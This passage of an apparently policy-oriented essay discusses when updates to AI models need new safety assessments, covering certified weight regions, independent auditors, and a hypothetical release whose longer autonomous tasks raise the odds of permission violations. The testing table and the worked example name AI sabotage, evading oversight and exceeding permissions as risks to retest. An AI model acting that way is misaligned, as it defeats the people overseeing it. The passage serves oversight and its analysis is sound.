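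Advance approval suits a medical device because the device has a defined use and doctors can often establish the right answer. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may discover what it can do only after training it. The developer could not credibly declare the effects of a new pre-training run in advance, but it could reasonably declare narrower changes, such as retraining a safety filter every month or improving the model's answers in a particular language, and specify the results each update must achieve.

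### Evidence that an update stayed within its scope

To keep using its old test results, a developer has to show that an update did not change behavior outside its declared scope. The most direct way is to test a random sample of requests from outside that scope. If 3,000 requests show no relevant change, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests would show one. The leakage experiments showed that this kind of bound is achievable for multiple-choice decisions but much harder to establish for open-ended chat. Sampling is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters, because ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million requests with the same confidence would take about three million clean results.

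Another approach is to prove in advance that certain updates cannot break a chosen property. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of possible weights in which the model is certain to meet a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. In simplified form, the region *T* must satisfy:

average error on the earlier task ≤ δ, for every set of weights in *T*

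Here δ is the highest error the developer will accept. The developer can then train the model on any new data by any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it. To protect several tasks, the developer keeps the weights inside the regions for all of those tasks.

A region containing only the current weights would be safe but permit no update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can certify. Finding the true largest region is computationally intractable, so they search among simple shapes, such as boxes with many dimensions. In tests on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to several languages, their method preserved earlier performance at least as well as methods that offer no guarantee.

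The guarantee covers only the property the developer chose. A model can stay above a minimum accuracy while many of its individual answers change. Nobody can yet write "does not deceive its users" as a formula to certify. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the developer estimates the property from a finite sample of data. For leading models, such proofs could supplement tests of a few well-defined properties, but they could not replace testing a broad sample of behavior.

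### Who decides whether a change is minor

The developer knows the most about a change and can classify it within hours, but it saves money by calling the change minor. Abbas and colleagues make a similar point about companies setting their own limits on failures, since looser limits make more systems look acceptable. They want regulators, independent experts or the people who bear the risks to help set the limits. At the least, they want companies to publish the limits and explain them.

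An auditor could work nearly as fast while being more independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate define which changes require a new review, and that companies tell their auditors before making such changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

An auditor still needs enough financial independence to disagree with a client. Brundage and colleagues argue that making payment independent of the audit's result is not enough, because an auditor may fear losing the next contract. In other industries, a client can threaten an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. Specialized AI auditors might struggle to keep each client below that level because there are so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues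 recommend barring lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they examine, and propose an oversight body like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

A regulator has the most authority, but it would be slow if it had to classify every edit to a system prompt. The FDA avoids this delay by approving categories of change and the tests for them, then letting the manufacturer decide whether each update fits. This works only if the agency understands the product well enough to judge the categories and tests.

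A rule for AI should probably have a regulator set the triggers, the developer classify each change and record its reasons, and an independent auditor re-examine a sample of the changes the developer classified as minor. The auditor should choose the sample and always include releases that fall just below a threshold.

### One release, from classification to testing

A hypothetical developer fully assessed Model 4.0 and has since released versions 4.1 and 4.2. It now wants to release 4.3, which can work on its own for eight hours instead of one. The developer trained it further on long tasks, gave it a larger computing budget for each task and added a tool for storing notes between steps. Each release has used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before it.

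Version 4.3 has about 3.4 times the effective compute of Model 4.0, so a fourfold threshold would not require a new assessment. The component trigger applies, however, because the developer has changed the computing budget and the tools. The capability trigger probably applies too, since a model that can complete a day's work unaided may have dangerous abilities that 4.0 lacked. The developer should therefore treat the change as major for any risk that longer work could affect, and could divide the testing like this:

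| Area | What the developer does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, evading oversight and exceeding permissions | Retest fully, with tasks lasting eight hours | Earlier tests stopped after an hour |
| Cyberattacks | Retest fully | Longer work lets the model combine many steps into an attack |
| Help with biological weapons | Repeat automated tests and add long planning tasks; repeat trials with people if the results have worsened | The training had another purpose, but longer planning might help an attacker |
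| Refusals, honesty and sycophancy in ordinary chat | Repeat automated tests and compare the results with 4.0 and 4.2 | The weights have changed, and these tests are cheap |
| Safety filter | Keep results for short messages if the filter is identical; test it on long tasks and stored notes | The filter has not changed, but the material it must check has |
| Protection of the weights against theft by outsiders | Keep the earlier review if the storage systems and access rules are the same | The update does not affect them |
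| Records of the original pre-training data | Keep | They describe a training run that has not changed |

If the developer could not decide whether an area was affected, it would have to investigate or retest that area, as in the method that aviation's advisory committee proposed.

The developer cannot simply carry over a good score on permissions, because longer tasks give the model more chances to exceed them. Suppose Model 4.0 exceeded its instructions in one step out of 1,000, and version 4.3 does so equally often. Assuming that the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 5 percent in a one-hour task of 50 steps and about 33 percent in an eight-hour task of 400 steps. The old result for a whole task no longer applies, even though the model's behavior at each step hasn't worsened. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it assumed that several MCAS activations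 would be no worse than one.

The new tests need not take months. If a model completed about 300 eight-hour tasks without a violation, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it would commit one in fewer than 1 percent of similar tasks. The tasks would take 2,400 hours of model time, but the developer could run them all at once and finish in a day. Designing realistic tasks and checking the records for violations would take longer.

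After the release, the developer might propose a plan for extending the limit from eight hours to ten, with a maximum rate of violations per task. If the rate did not exceed the agreed maximum, the developer could extend the limit without another full review. A plan for "longer autonomous work" in general would be too vague, because nobody could tell in advance which tests would be sufficient.

### Cost, delayed fixes and evasion

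Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that complete revalidation after every update is often impractical because of cost, delay or lack of access to the original data. Testing by area would reduce this burden but not eliminate it. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced changes.

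Delay is a more serious objection when an update fixes a danger. If people are using a newly discovered trick to get instructions for a weapon, the developer should not have to wait weeks for permission to block it. A rule could let developers tighten a safeguard or return to an assessed version immediately, if they disclosed the change and completed the tests within a fixed period. OpenAI, for instance, restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that people had already been using.

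This exception would have to be narrow, since a company can describe almost any change as a safety improvement. Boeing added MCAS, for example, to remedy a handling problem. Permission for an emergency change should expire automatically if the developer does not finish the tests on time. The exception should not cover new tools or greater autonomy.

A fixed reference model would stop developers from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small releases, and a component trigger would catch changes they moved from the weights into the surrounding software. Developers could still train a model to pass the tests. They could also argue that a new capability is only an improvement to an old one, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as part of the speed trim system. They have the most reason to do so when a single classification decides between a full assessment and none. They gain less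 by understating a change if a larger one only adds more areas to retest.
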